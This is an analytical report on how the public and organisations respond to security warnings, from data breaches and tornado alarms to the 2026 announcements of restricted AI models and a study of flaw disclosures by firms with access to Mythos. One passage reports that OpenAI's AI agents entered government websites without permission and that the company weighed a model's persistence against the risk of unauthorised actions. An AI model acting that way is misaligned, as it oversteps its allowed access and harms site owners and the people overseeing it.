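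In *I've Got Nothing to Lose*, Zou, Mhaidli and colleagues (2018) interviewed 24 people about four months after news of a breach at a large credit bureau. Twenty knew of the breach, and 19 named identity theft as a likely result. Yet 17 did not assume that it would affect them, and 14 had taken no protective action. Some thought thieves would go after richer people, the "big fish" belief again. Six took the absence of trouble so far as a sign that they needed to do nothing, and one of them said, "I wait until something bad happens and then I will react to it".

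Credit freezes were also confusing and inconvenient. Half of the interviewees thought a credit freeze meant freezing their credit cards. Each freeze covered only one bureau, so people needed three, and each typically cost $5 to $10 to place and the same to lift. Only one interviewee paid for all three after the breach. Five interviewees read on Equifax's website that their information "might have been impacted", and most of them did not know how to interpret this. The four interviewees who heard about a protective step from someone they trusted, such as a colleague or a well-known security writer, took it.

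Only a few of these people sound fatalistic. One said that a victim of identity theft "would just be helpless", and another said that nobody could hurt her because her credit was already so bad. Most expected to escape harm or did not think the protection was worth the money.

### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

Blascak and Toh found that people in states heavily affected by one data breach were more likely to protect themselves after a later one. In 2015, the health insurer Anthem announced a breach that exposed at least a quarter of the population in some states. After the later Equifax announcement, people in those states were 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points more likely to freeze their credit than people without that history, a relative increase of about 30%. Most of them had probably suffered no fraud in between, yet they didn't start ignoring alarms, as people might after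 repeated warnings without harm. They may instead have learned what a freeze was. The researchers knew only which state people lived in, not whose data the hackers had taken, so other differences between states could account for part of the increase.

The Anthem breach was real, however, and a false alarm is a warning about something that never happens. Most of the evidence on those comes from tornadoes. The US National Weather Service calculates a false-alarm ratio for its tornado warnings:

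*False-alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + warnings followed by a tornado)*

Nationally, 74% of tornado warnings were false alarms over the five years before a study by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*. The rate varies widely by area, and *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used this variation to analyse tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths from a tornado were 12% to 29% higher, other things being equal. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe who took shelter, so their study cannot confirm the obvious explanation that residents had learned to ignore warnings.

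Studies that ask people how they responded to warnings disagree about whether false alarms make them less likely to act. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people within a month of a tornado warning and found that a county's false-alarm ratio predicted whether they had taken protective action. The ratio did not predict how common people thought false alarms were, although it should have if they were consciously discounting the warnings. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between the actual ratio and protective action in the south-eastern United States. People there who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. Earlier studies of hurricanes and floods, which Trainor and colleagues review, mostly found no cry-wolf effect either.

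LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, in which some groups received many more false alarms than others. Participants saw a temperature forecast and a recommendation, then decided, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and it froze. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, while a slight reduction in the rate made no reliable difference. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made participants more likely to follow the recommendation and improved their decisions.

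False alarms therefore probably make people less likely to act on warnings, at least when false alarms are very common, but people still act on some warnings. In Simmons and Sutter's data, how much notice people received affected casualties about as much as false alarms did, which would be hard to explain if nobody acted on the warnings.

Tornado forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing a warning, which reduces false alarms but also means they miss more tornadoes and give people less time, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that he saw merit in cutting false alarms, although his 2009 analysis with Sutter suggested that the gains and losses would roughly cancel out. An AI company that waited for certainty before warning anyone would face the same trade-off.

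### Warnings that look false because they worked

Sometimes an alarm seems false because people acted on it. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared that on January 1, 2000, these programs would read the year as 1900. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Few serious failures followed, and many people decided that the experts had exaggerated, but successful repairs would have had the same result. Commentators often call this the prevention paradox, although epidemiologists use that term for something else.

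Suppose 1,000 organisations have a flaw that attackers would exploit in 30% of unpatched systems. After a warning, 950 of them patch in time, and attackers break into 15 of the remaining 50. The warning should be judged by that rate of 15 in 50, or 30%, because only the unpatched organisations show what would have happened to the rest. A newspaper report that a supposedly catastrophic flaw harmed only 1.5% of organisations would be misleading, because that figure includes the 950 that patched.

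Sceptics about the year-2000 repairs pointed to countries such as Italy, which had spent much less on them and also had few failures. Defenders answered that these countries depended less on computers and used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired. Both sides could be partly right, since some repairs may have been essential and others a waste of money.

The evidence on Heartbleed is better, because Durumeric and colleagues could search stored traffic from three research networks and a decoy server. They found no attempt to exploit the flaw before its disclosure, and the first came within 22 hours afterward. By the end of April they had recorded 5,948 attempts, although about two-thirds came from two services that tested sites for the flaw. Seven attackers succeeded against 12 machines, not counting the decoy. The danger was real, even though a site that patched on the first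 day might never have noticed it. The timing also suggests that the disclosure prompted the attacks, which is a good argument for withholding the details of unfixed flaws, as Anthropic did.

OpenAI eventually made GPT-2, which critics often cite as a false alarm, available to everyone. A warning about a model that stays restricted is harder to judge, because nobody sees what attackers would have done with the model. If few attacks follow the announcement, supporters can credit the restriction and the patches, while sceptics can say the danger never existed. Only comparisons between protected and unprotected systems could settle this disagreement.

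### Which alarms led to action

The steps that people took most often after these alarms were cheap and complete in themselves.

| Step | Share that took it | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| Patch Heartbleed (popular sites still vulnerable after two days) | 73% within a month | One free update |
| Replace the certificate (same sites) | 10% within a month | A new key, a new certificate and cancelling the old one |
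| Change the password on a breached site | 13% within three months | A few minutes, and a new password to remember |
| Freeze a credit file at Equifax | From 0.7% of people to 2.8% | A request to Equifax, and two more to other bureaus for full protection |

All four steps had a name and published instructions, so naming a remedy is not enough. Effort may explain much of the difference, but so may the audience, since website operators were doing their jobs while people who froze their credit did it in their own time. But audience can't explain why, within the same group of sites, seven times as many operators patched as replaced their certificates.

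Some of the largest effects came from fixes that one organisation made for many others. Two weeks after the Heartbleed disclosure, the share of all encrypted servers that were vulnerable fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a single day, mainly because a few hosting companies patched their machines in bulk, which did not require their customers to read anything. The evidence is strongest for direct emails, because they are the only factor that researchers assigned at random.

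The evidence that deadlines prompt action is weaker. The year-2000 problem had a fixed deadline, and organisations did the work in time. The Equifax breach had no deadline, and several of Zou and colleagues' interviewees were still waiting for a reason to act. But the two cases differ in too many other ways to show how much a deadline contributes.

Heartbleed is a limited guide to the April 2026 announcement because it was a single flaw, a patch was available from the first day, and anyone could test whether a particular site was vulnerable. Anthropic described thousands of flaws, many still unfixed, and could not safely tell people which of their systems had them. Most readers of the announcement were in a similar position to the owners of the vulnerable printers and cameras, who had no patch to install. The Heartbleed results will apply better to the later notices that software makers send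 when each patch is ready.

In a data breach, the harm has already begun and the company reporting it is usually at fault. Nine of the people Zou and colleagues interviewed trusted Equifax less after its breach. One refused its free credit monitoring because it had failed to protect the information it already held and he saw no reason to trust it with more. An AI company that announces a dangerous model has not lost anyone's data, but people could distrust it in the same way if it offers its own product as the protection.

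A tornado warning covers a particular place for a short time, so residents can later find out whether a tornado came. A statement that AI models will soon help criminals break into software specifies no place or deadline, so nobody can say when it has turned out to be false. People will still form opinions about how often AI companies have been wrong. In both tornado studies that measured such opinions about warnings, they had no reliable connection with the actual record.

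## How announcements spread through news and marketing

Most people hear about a dangerous AI model from a journalist, columnist, official, employer or firm marketing a product, and few read the AI company's own account. Any of these sources can make the danger sound greater or smaller, leave out the AI company's advice, or point out its commercial interest. The warning people react to may therefore differ a good deal from the one the company wrote.

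### Announcements from 2019 to November 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write paragraphs of plausible text. It published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and abuse in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The announcements of 2026 came much closer together:

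- March 26: Anthropic had left a draft announcement of Mythos in a public data store, among nearly 3,000 other unpublished files, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*.
- April 7: Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders access to the model.
- April 14: OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work, to vetted defenders only. It set out the terms in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).
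- June 2: Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later it released a slightly stronger model, Mythos 5, as Epoch AI noted in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).
- June 26: OpenAI agreed, at the Trump administration's request, to start its newest model with customers the government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*).
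- August 7: OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the top level on its own scale, in its coming model Astra. This news appeared in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18 OpenAI paused some model work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).
- September 28: OpenAI held back a new version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.
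- September 30: Google gave its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners, as Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. On October 13 it opened the model to everyone, in a post by Kavukcuoglu (2026), *Gemini 4 Argon*.
- November 24: Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful models, according to Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*.

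The companies' reasons changed during the year. In April, Anthropic worried that people would use its model to break into software, and installing updates protects against some of those attacks. By September, OpenAI was worried about how the model itself behaved. It had to weigh GPT-6.1 Astra's greater persistence at finishing tasks against the risk of unauthorised actions. Shortly before, the company had disclosed that its AI agents had entered government websites without permission. Changing phone settings does not protect a household against that, so someone who hears only that a model is "too dangerous to release" cannot tell whether they can do anything to protect themselves.

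OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for almost nine months, while Google opened Argon to the public after 13 days. Google's short delay looks more like a staggered launch than a judgement that the model was too dangerous to release.

### From a leaked draft to a meeting of bank chiefs

Anthropic had drafted its warning about Mythos as part of a product launch. Nolan reported that the leaked draft already had headings and a publication date. It had two versions that differed only in the model's name, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). In the draft, Anthropic called the model "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" and warned that a wave of models would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. The data store also held plans for a retreat at which European chief executives would try unreleased Claude features.

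In its April 7 announcement, Anthropic warned of severe consequences but also saw "reason for optimism", because the same abilities help defenders find and fix flaws. Two days later the newsletter Tech Brew described Mythos as "dangerous enough that the company isn't selling it", although Anthropic had said it would charge participants $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output. Tech Brew also reported Anthropic as saying that Mythos could take down a Fortune 100 company and break into national defence systems. The announcement doesn't contain that claim, though Tech Brew may have taken it from another source.

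Columnists and commentators went further than Anthropic had. Thomas Friedman, in the column that Newport quotes, wrote that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist group would have "the ability to hack any major infrastructure system". Anthropic had said only that flawed software runs such systems. In Anthropic's technical post of the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues wrote that Mythos "mostly saturates" the company's benchmarks, meaning that its scores were too close to the maximum to measure further progress. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a popular retelling of Anthropic's documents, changed this to a claim that Mythos saturates "all existing ways of testing" a model's hacking ability.

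On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure that the banks knew of the risk and were defending their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Many of the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings, so the summons was less dramatic than it sounds. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, made this point on Fox News, as reported in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026).

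Hassett also said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out", which made the company's own decision sound like an agreement with the government. But Anthropic had said it was holding the model back because it first needed safeguards to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with US officials before the announcement, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thought the meeting "was undoubtedly a reflection of those discussions". If so, people who read Anthropic's warning and then the report of the meeting had heard much the same evidence twice, though they could easily have taken the report as independent confirmation of the danger. Each new meeting also made the news. The Bank of Canada met Canadian banks on April 10, and the Bank of England was planning to meet British banks and insurers.

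Firms that sell security or advice then passed the warning on to their customers. Sullivan & Cromwell listed measures for companies, including investment in threat detection, and suggested that they consider using AI models for defence. In *Mythos or mirage*, Jowers (2026) of the consultancy Airbus Protect urged security teams to look past the marketing, though the post also promoted the firm's expertise. Anthropic's first suggestion to defenders was to use AI models already on sale, and its first example was its own Claude Opus 4.6. Such firms have reason both to repeat advice that newspapers leave out and to keep their customers worried.

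### How a warning grows or shrinks in the retelling

The public sometimes worries much more or much less about a hazard than experts do. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed an explanation in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988). They compared news of a hazard to a signal passing through relay stations, such as scientists, government agencies, journalists, campaigners and friends. Each station picks out parts of the message, strengthens or weakens them, and adds an interpretation. Heavy coverage, open disagreement between experts and dramatic language tend to strengthen the signal. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as new rules or lost sales, which produce more news.

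The bank meeting fits this account well. Officials responded to information about Mythos, and news of their response made the danger seem greater. People who had ignored a technical claim about software might still notice that the Treasury secretary was worried.

Retelling can also weaken a warning. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute stated that it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no defenders. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". That claim is more reassuring than the evaluation supports, because the institute had not tested hardened networks.

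Sceptics also simplified their evidence. Newport reported that small, cheap models had "recovered much of the same analysis" when given the flaws that Anthropic had highlighted. A reader replied in the comments by quoting AISLE, the security start-up that ran the test. AISLE had shown the models the faulty code directly, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to search whole programs for flaws. AISLE described its results as an upper limit on what the small models could do unaided.

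Kasperson and colleagues' framework describes such episodes better than it predicts them, because almost any outcome can count as amplification or attenuation. Using it also requires knowing how large the risk is, and in April 2026 nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could judge that. Researchers can compare a journalist's wording with Anthropic's, but a calm headline may have been as inaccurate as an alarming one.

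### Headlines and missing advice

News outlets differed in how they described OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News ran the headline *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, and the Associated Press called the decision a delay. The Irish Times and AFP used stronger verbs in their headlines, *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) and *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Unlike a delay, which suggests that OpenAI expects to fix a fault, a cancellation suggests that it has given up on the model.

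With Argon, outlets disagreed about whether the news concerned a danger. Google presented it as a product launch, and Kavukcuoglu's first post, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), was subtitled "our next era of frontier intelligence". Three outlets covered it within an hour and a half. Axios welcomed a "long-awaited" model in its headline, and Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, told gadget enthusiasts that they couldn't try it yet. AFP published *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In every version of the story, Google had started with a small group, but only AFP's headline was a warning.

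Journalists often get the blame for exaggeration that began in a press release. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner et al., 2014) compared 462 press releases from leading British universities with the research they described and with 668 resulting news stories. When a press release contained exaggerated advice, 58% of the stories did too, compared with 17% when it did not. For overstated claims about cause and effect, the figures were 81% and 18%. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. It found little evidence that exaggeration led to more coverage.

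Some overstatement about Mythos can be traced to Anthropic's decision to put an important caveat in a footnote. In the main text, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos had produced working attacks on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine 181 times, while Opus 4.6 had managed only two in several hundred attempts. The footnote explained that the test version of Firefox lacked some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. A journalist who copied the main text accurately would still have exaggerated the danger to people using Firefox. Philo Groves, a security researcher cited by Newport, raised this objection.

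Advice seems to have disappeared more completely than the caveats. None of these four news articles named a step for readers to take: Nolan's on the leak, Tech Brew's on the announcement, Bloomberg's on the bank meeting and Beaumont's on OpenAI's delay. The sample is very small and was not random. Even if half of all such articles contained advice, four random ones would contain none about 6% of the time. But the result fits Rader and Wash's finding that security news focuses on consequences.

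Journalists could have found advice to quote. Carlini and colleagues urged "software users and administrators" to install security updates faster and to switch on automatic updates wherever possible. But this advice came near the end of a very long technical post, after pages on the inner workings of Linux, and not in the announcement most reporters would have read. The AI Security Institute recommended regular updates, strong access controls and good record-keeping, but addressed this advice to organisations. Anthropic could have put one sentence about automatic updates next to its warning, so that journalists would have had to choose to leave it out.

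The coverage also did little to help people judge their own risk of harm. In September the Science Media Centre, a London press office, collected scientists' comments in *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, supported OpenAI's decision but pointed out that the information released did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

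### When people notice a sales motive

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (1994), by the marketing researchers Friestad and Wright, describes how people learn over a lifetime to recognise attempts to persuade them. They form beliefs about which tactics persuaders use, why they use them and how to respond. Recognising a message as a tactic changes its meaning, because people then consider what the speaker wants as well as the content. They may discount the message, or decide that the tactic is fair and the content useful.

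A simple calculation shows why discounting can be reasonable. The effect of a warning on somebody's belief depends on how much more likely the company is to issue it when the danger is real:

*Odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)*

Suppose two people both think there is a 30% chance that a model is as dangerous as its maker claims. They agree that the company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were that dangerous. The first thinks it would issue the warning only 20% of the time if the model were not that dangerous, so the warning multiplies the odds by 4.5 and raises the probability to 66%. The second thinks the company would issue the warning 80% of the time anyway, to attract customers, so the warning multiplies the odds by only 1.125 and raises the probability to 33%.

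The cynical reader learns almost nothing from the warning but has no reason to lower their estimate below 30%. A sales motive makes a claim less informative without making it false. Newport advises discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until outsiders verify them. This makes sense as a rule about evidence, but it doesn't justify assuming the danger is unreal.

Anthropic's announcement had several signs of a sales motive, including the price, a list of famous partners and test scores on which Mythos beat every other model. A week later, OpenAI announced its own restricted model in more welcoming language. It cited the principle of "democratized access" and said it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", although it too was choosing who could use GPT-5.4-Cyber. The announcement also promoted OpenAI's security product, Codex Security.

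Warnings from employees look less like advertising than company announcements do. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources for her November report, some of whom feared that executives would choose profit over safety. People who distrust the companies may find such sources more credible, but anonymous claims are hard to check, and the people making them may have their own aims in internal disputes. Her headline referred to models "too powerful to ever release", but some of the insiders she cited thought the problem was fixable.

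### The charge of fear-based marketing

Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's main competitor, was the most prominent person to accuse the company of selling through fear. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell "a bomb shelter for $100 million", but only to customers they choose. Altman also conceded that some of the safety concerns were real.

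Altman's comparison is partly fair, since Anthropic chose who received access and later charged for it. But the $100 million was the maximum value of free model use that Anthropic would give participants, not a price it charged them. Altman was also criticising a competitor, so self-interest is a reason to discount his claim as well as Anthropic's. OpenAI issued its own warnings about Astra in August.

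Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in AI safety assessment, criticised Anthropic for not giving a false-positive rate, here the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. Without that rate, the number of reported flaws means little. A model that reports 5,000 flaws has found 4,500 real ones if 10% of the reports are false, but only 1,000 if 80% are. In the second case, volunteers would have 4,000 false reports to rule out.

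Anthropic had said that its contractors checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. This only partly addresses Khlaaf's criticism, because Anthropic sent the reports that looked most severe to human checkers first, and the model had already filtered out weak ones. The 198 were therefore probably not typical of the thousands still waiting. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, later received one report of a real but minor flaw and four false reports, according to Epoch AI. Yet they and the internet company Cloudflare both remarked on how few false positives there were.

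Newport mainly objected that Mythos was not as new as it sounded. Researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known flaws they gave it, and Anthropic had already used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 previously unknown flaws. On a well-known security benchmark, Mythos scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which Newport considered solid progress but no "nightmarish leap".

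Anthropic's decision to turn customers away seems to count against the charge, since a company interested only in sales would normally sell to everyone, but it is unclear how much revenue Anthropic gave up. It had described the model in the leaked draft as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so it might have had to limit access anyway. The free credits probably cost it less than their list price of $100 million. A restricted model can also impress investors, and by August both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public.

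Independent tests are better evidence. The AI Security Institute found that Mythos succeeded in 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. With only ten attempts, Mythos's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms.

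Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measured how well models build exploits (working attacks on known flaws). Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI explains that people who found it no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often looking at results for an early version, or at tests on which both models scored near the maximum. Scores near the maximum may also have made the improvement Newport discussed look smaller than it was.

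Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Organisations reported many more flaws after April, but Anthropic's programme had also paid for much more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. But Anthropic later said in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (2026), by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, that one of its main reasons for restricting Mythos was the model's ability to build complete attacks. Showing that small models can recognise the same flaws does not rebut that reason. Still, Anthropic had invited the criticism by emphasising in April the thousands of flaws Mythos had found.

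### Truth and motive

Anthropic's warning could be true, sincere and good for business, just as a smoke alarm company may quote accurate figures on house fires because the figures help sell alarms. The charge of fear-based marketing is partly about the facts and partly about Anthropic's motives, and the facts are much easier to settle with evidence.

Tests have already shown that Mythos was clearly better than earlier models at building attacks, so people who dismissed the announcement as mere hype were wrong. Friedman's claim about hacking any major infrastructure system went well beyond the evidence. In the AI Security Institute's first tests, Mythos failed to complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment, though it got stuck on the simulation's ordinary computers and not on the equipment itself. It later succeeded in three of ten attempts.

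Outsiders will also be able to check more of Anthropic's claims about individual flaws. On April 7, the company published hashes of 15 documents, each describing a flaw, and promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Other researchers will then have to read the documents to judge whether the flaws are real. The 15 flaws are a tiny sample of the thousands Anthropic described, and Anthropic chose which ones to include.

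There is less evidence about motives, and a company's staff may have several at once. Decisions that go against a company's own interests are better evidence of its motives than its statements are. The day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which left it without a new flagship model at an awkward time. This is some evidence that the concern was sincere, although the company was also under public pressure after its agents' unauthorised actions.

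How much Anthropic's motive matters depends on the decision. A bank deciding how quickly to install patches needs to know what attackers can do with such models, and the independent tests help show this whatever Anthropic hoped to gain. There is much more reason to ask who profits from the warning when a bank is deciding whether to buy Anthropic's model as protection, or when a legislator is considering rules that would favour a few large developers.

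## What organisations and households did after the 2026 announcements

Within six months, firms with early access to Mythos had published, and usually fixed, more than twice as many flaws in their own software as expected from earlier trends. Records for organisations that only run software are much weaker, and hardly any exist for households.

### Software makers with early access

When a firm confirms a flaw in its software, it normally releases a patch and adds an entry to an international catalogue at about the same time. Finding and fixing flaws is the main protective action software makers can take, so these entries are a good record of what they did. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used the entries to compare 13 firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The 13 were the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic,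 and IBM, which joined in May. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of the 267 could get access to Mythos.

The method, called difference-in-differences, is a subtraction:

*Effect of access = change at firms with access − change at firms without it*

Subtracting the change at the Chinese firms removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general improvement in AI tools. Mosk compared percentage changes because a Glasswing firm published about 29 flaws a month before the launch, while the average Chinese firm published fewer than one. Access raised disclosures by about 120% (0.784 on a logarithmic scale), or 36 extra flaws per firm per month. With only 13 firms in the Glasswing group, the true figure could plausibly be between 40% and 240%.

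The firms disclosed many more serious flaws, so they were not padding the count with trivial ones. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which allow the most damage, rose by about 150%, and disclosures of flaws that an attacker can use over the internet without a password roughly doubled. The typical delay between registering a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22. Clearing out old reports would have made that delay longer, so a backlog does not explain the increase.

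Finding more flaws could have overwhelmed the people who fix them. Mosk tested this using flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, an outside programme, had reported to software makers on known dates. Glasswing firms fixed these as quickly as before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. But the test covers only flaws that firms have already fixed and published. Anthropic said in May that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, most of them still secret. The 13 firms' extra disclosures came to about 470 a month, and at that rate, publishing 10,000 would take almost two years. Fixing may therefore have become a bottleneck that outsiders can't see.

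### Why fewer zero-days per flaw does not mean fewer attacks

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers are already using when it becomes public. Mosk found that the chance of a newly published Glasswing flaw being a zero-day fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms. The number of zero-days did not change, so this fall does not show that Mythos prevented most such attacks.

The zero-day share fell mainly because the firms published so many other flaws. Before the launch, the 13 firms published about 377 flaws a month, of which about four, or 1.1%, were zero-days. With 36 extra flaws per firm, the total rises to 845. If four of those are zero-days, the share falls by more than half, to 0.5%, even though attackers are using as many flaws as before. Mosk makes the same point and calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

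Publishing a flaw gives attackers information, but Mosk found no sign that doubling the number of disclosures led to many more attacks in the first three months after publication. Because zero-days are so rare, the data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Most of the zero-days that attackers used in those months were also developed before the launch, so any preventive effect of Mythos would show up later.

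### Outside researchers

Independent researchers find many of the flaws in companies' software, and often earn a reward, called a bug bounty, for each valid report. They did not get access to Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers, each credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China. They did not become less active overall.

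If this shift is real, some of the benefit of Mythos reached firms that had no access to it. But among the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing software, reports on that software fell by only about one flaw per researcher every two years. Those reports had already been falling gradually during 2025, so Mythos may explain only part of the decline.

### How much was due to alarm

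Every firm in the study could have known about Anthropic's warning, but only some had the tool. If alarm alone had been enough to make firms search their software, disclosures should have risen sharply among all of them. Disclosures by Chinese firms rose 23%, from 157 a month in the six months before the launch to 193 a month in the six months after it.

Chinese firms work under different rules and may have paid less attention to an American company, so a closer comparison is with 26 large firms outside China that were not partners at the launch, such as Adobe, Intel and SAP. In Mosk's monthly counts, these firms disclosed roughly 170 flaws a month both before the launch and in April and May, leaving out Oracle, which publishes many of its flaws in quarterly batches. Over the same period, the Glasswing firms went from about 340 a month to about 670. Mosk's formal comparison, which includes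 Oracle and gives a small firm as much weight as Google, puts the effect of access at about 40% in those two months. This estimate is less certain. The comparison stops in May because some of the 26 firms may have received Mythos when Anthropic expanded the programme in June.

The timing also counts against alarm as the main cause of the rise. Disclosures by Glasswing firms nearly doubled in March, when partners were already using Mythos but Anthropic had not yet announced it. The partners presumably knew from Anthropic how capable the model was, but the public alarm did not begin until April, so it could not have started the rise.

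These results support the idea that firms protect themselves when they can do something effective, and that a warning without a new tool changes little in the first two months. Every firm that had Mythos had also heard the warning, so the results don't show whether firms would have used the tool without being alarmed. To test that, Anthropic would have had to give Mythos to some firms that saw no particular danger.

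The results also reflect ability, whereas efficacy in Witte's theory is a belief. A firm without Mythos could have been entirely confident in its security team and still have found fewer flaws because its tools were weaker. Glasswing firms also received free use of the model and had publicly promised to find flaws, which gave them a reputation to protect. Any of these factors could have helped them find more flaws.

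The explanation fits badly with the finding that the firms' own staff accounted for only about a third of the total rise, even though they found eight times as many flaws as before (32 a month per firm, up from four). Reports from outside also roughly tripled, mostly from people credited with no flaws in 2024. Some may have worked for other partners, since Mosk counts a discovery as internal only if the finder works for the firm whose software has the flaw. Others may have used the improved AI models on public sale, or become interested because of the publicity. Alarm may therefore have done more to attract new people to look for flaws than to change what large firms did.

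### Limits of the comparison

Anthropic chose some of the largest software makers in the world as partners, and they might have pulled ahead of smaller Chinese firms in 2026 even without Mythos. To test for this, Mosk compared the two groups' trends in the months before access and found no reliable difference. He also found no effect when he treated April 2025 as the launch date. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also barred, did not change the result, but this was a weak test because they contributed only ten flaws.

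Chinese law requires firms to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. Mosk found that Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after Mythos launched in April, and that outside researchers received more credit for flaws in Chinese products. If the authorities had become more secretive, Chinese disclosures would instead have fallen, making the effect of Mythos look larger. Mosk could not rule out that officials held back flaws that never reached any public database.

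Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches, which is the most important limit for everyone outside Microsoft. Microsoft's extra patches make a bank or a household safer only once it installs them.

### Organisations that only run software

These organisations now have more fixes to install. By Mosk's count, Microsoft disclosed about 100 flaws a month before the launch and 592 a month from June to September. The work has not grown sixfold, because one update can fix dozens of flaws, but each update now changes more of the system and testers have more to check.

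The most widely quoted figure on how fast organisations patch comes from the credit-rating firm Moody's. It found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using, and 107 days to patch others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). Moody's published this in October 2026 but used data from February, covering flaws disclosed over the previous two years. The data therefore predate the Mythos announcement and can't show how organisations responded to it.

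Patching times for exploited flaws are still a useful baseline. Evidence that attackers are using a flaw is about the most specific warning a security team can get, yet patches for such flaws arrived only 20 days sooner than patches for other flaws. Even that difference might exist partly because attackers may prefer products that are easier to patch. If real attacks speed up patching this little, a general warning about AI probably has a smaller effect.

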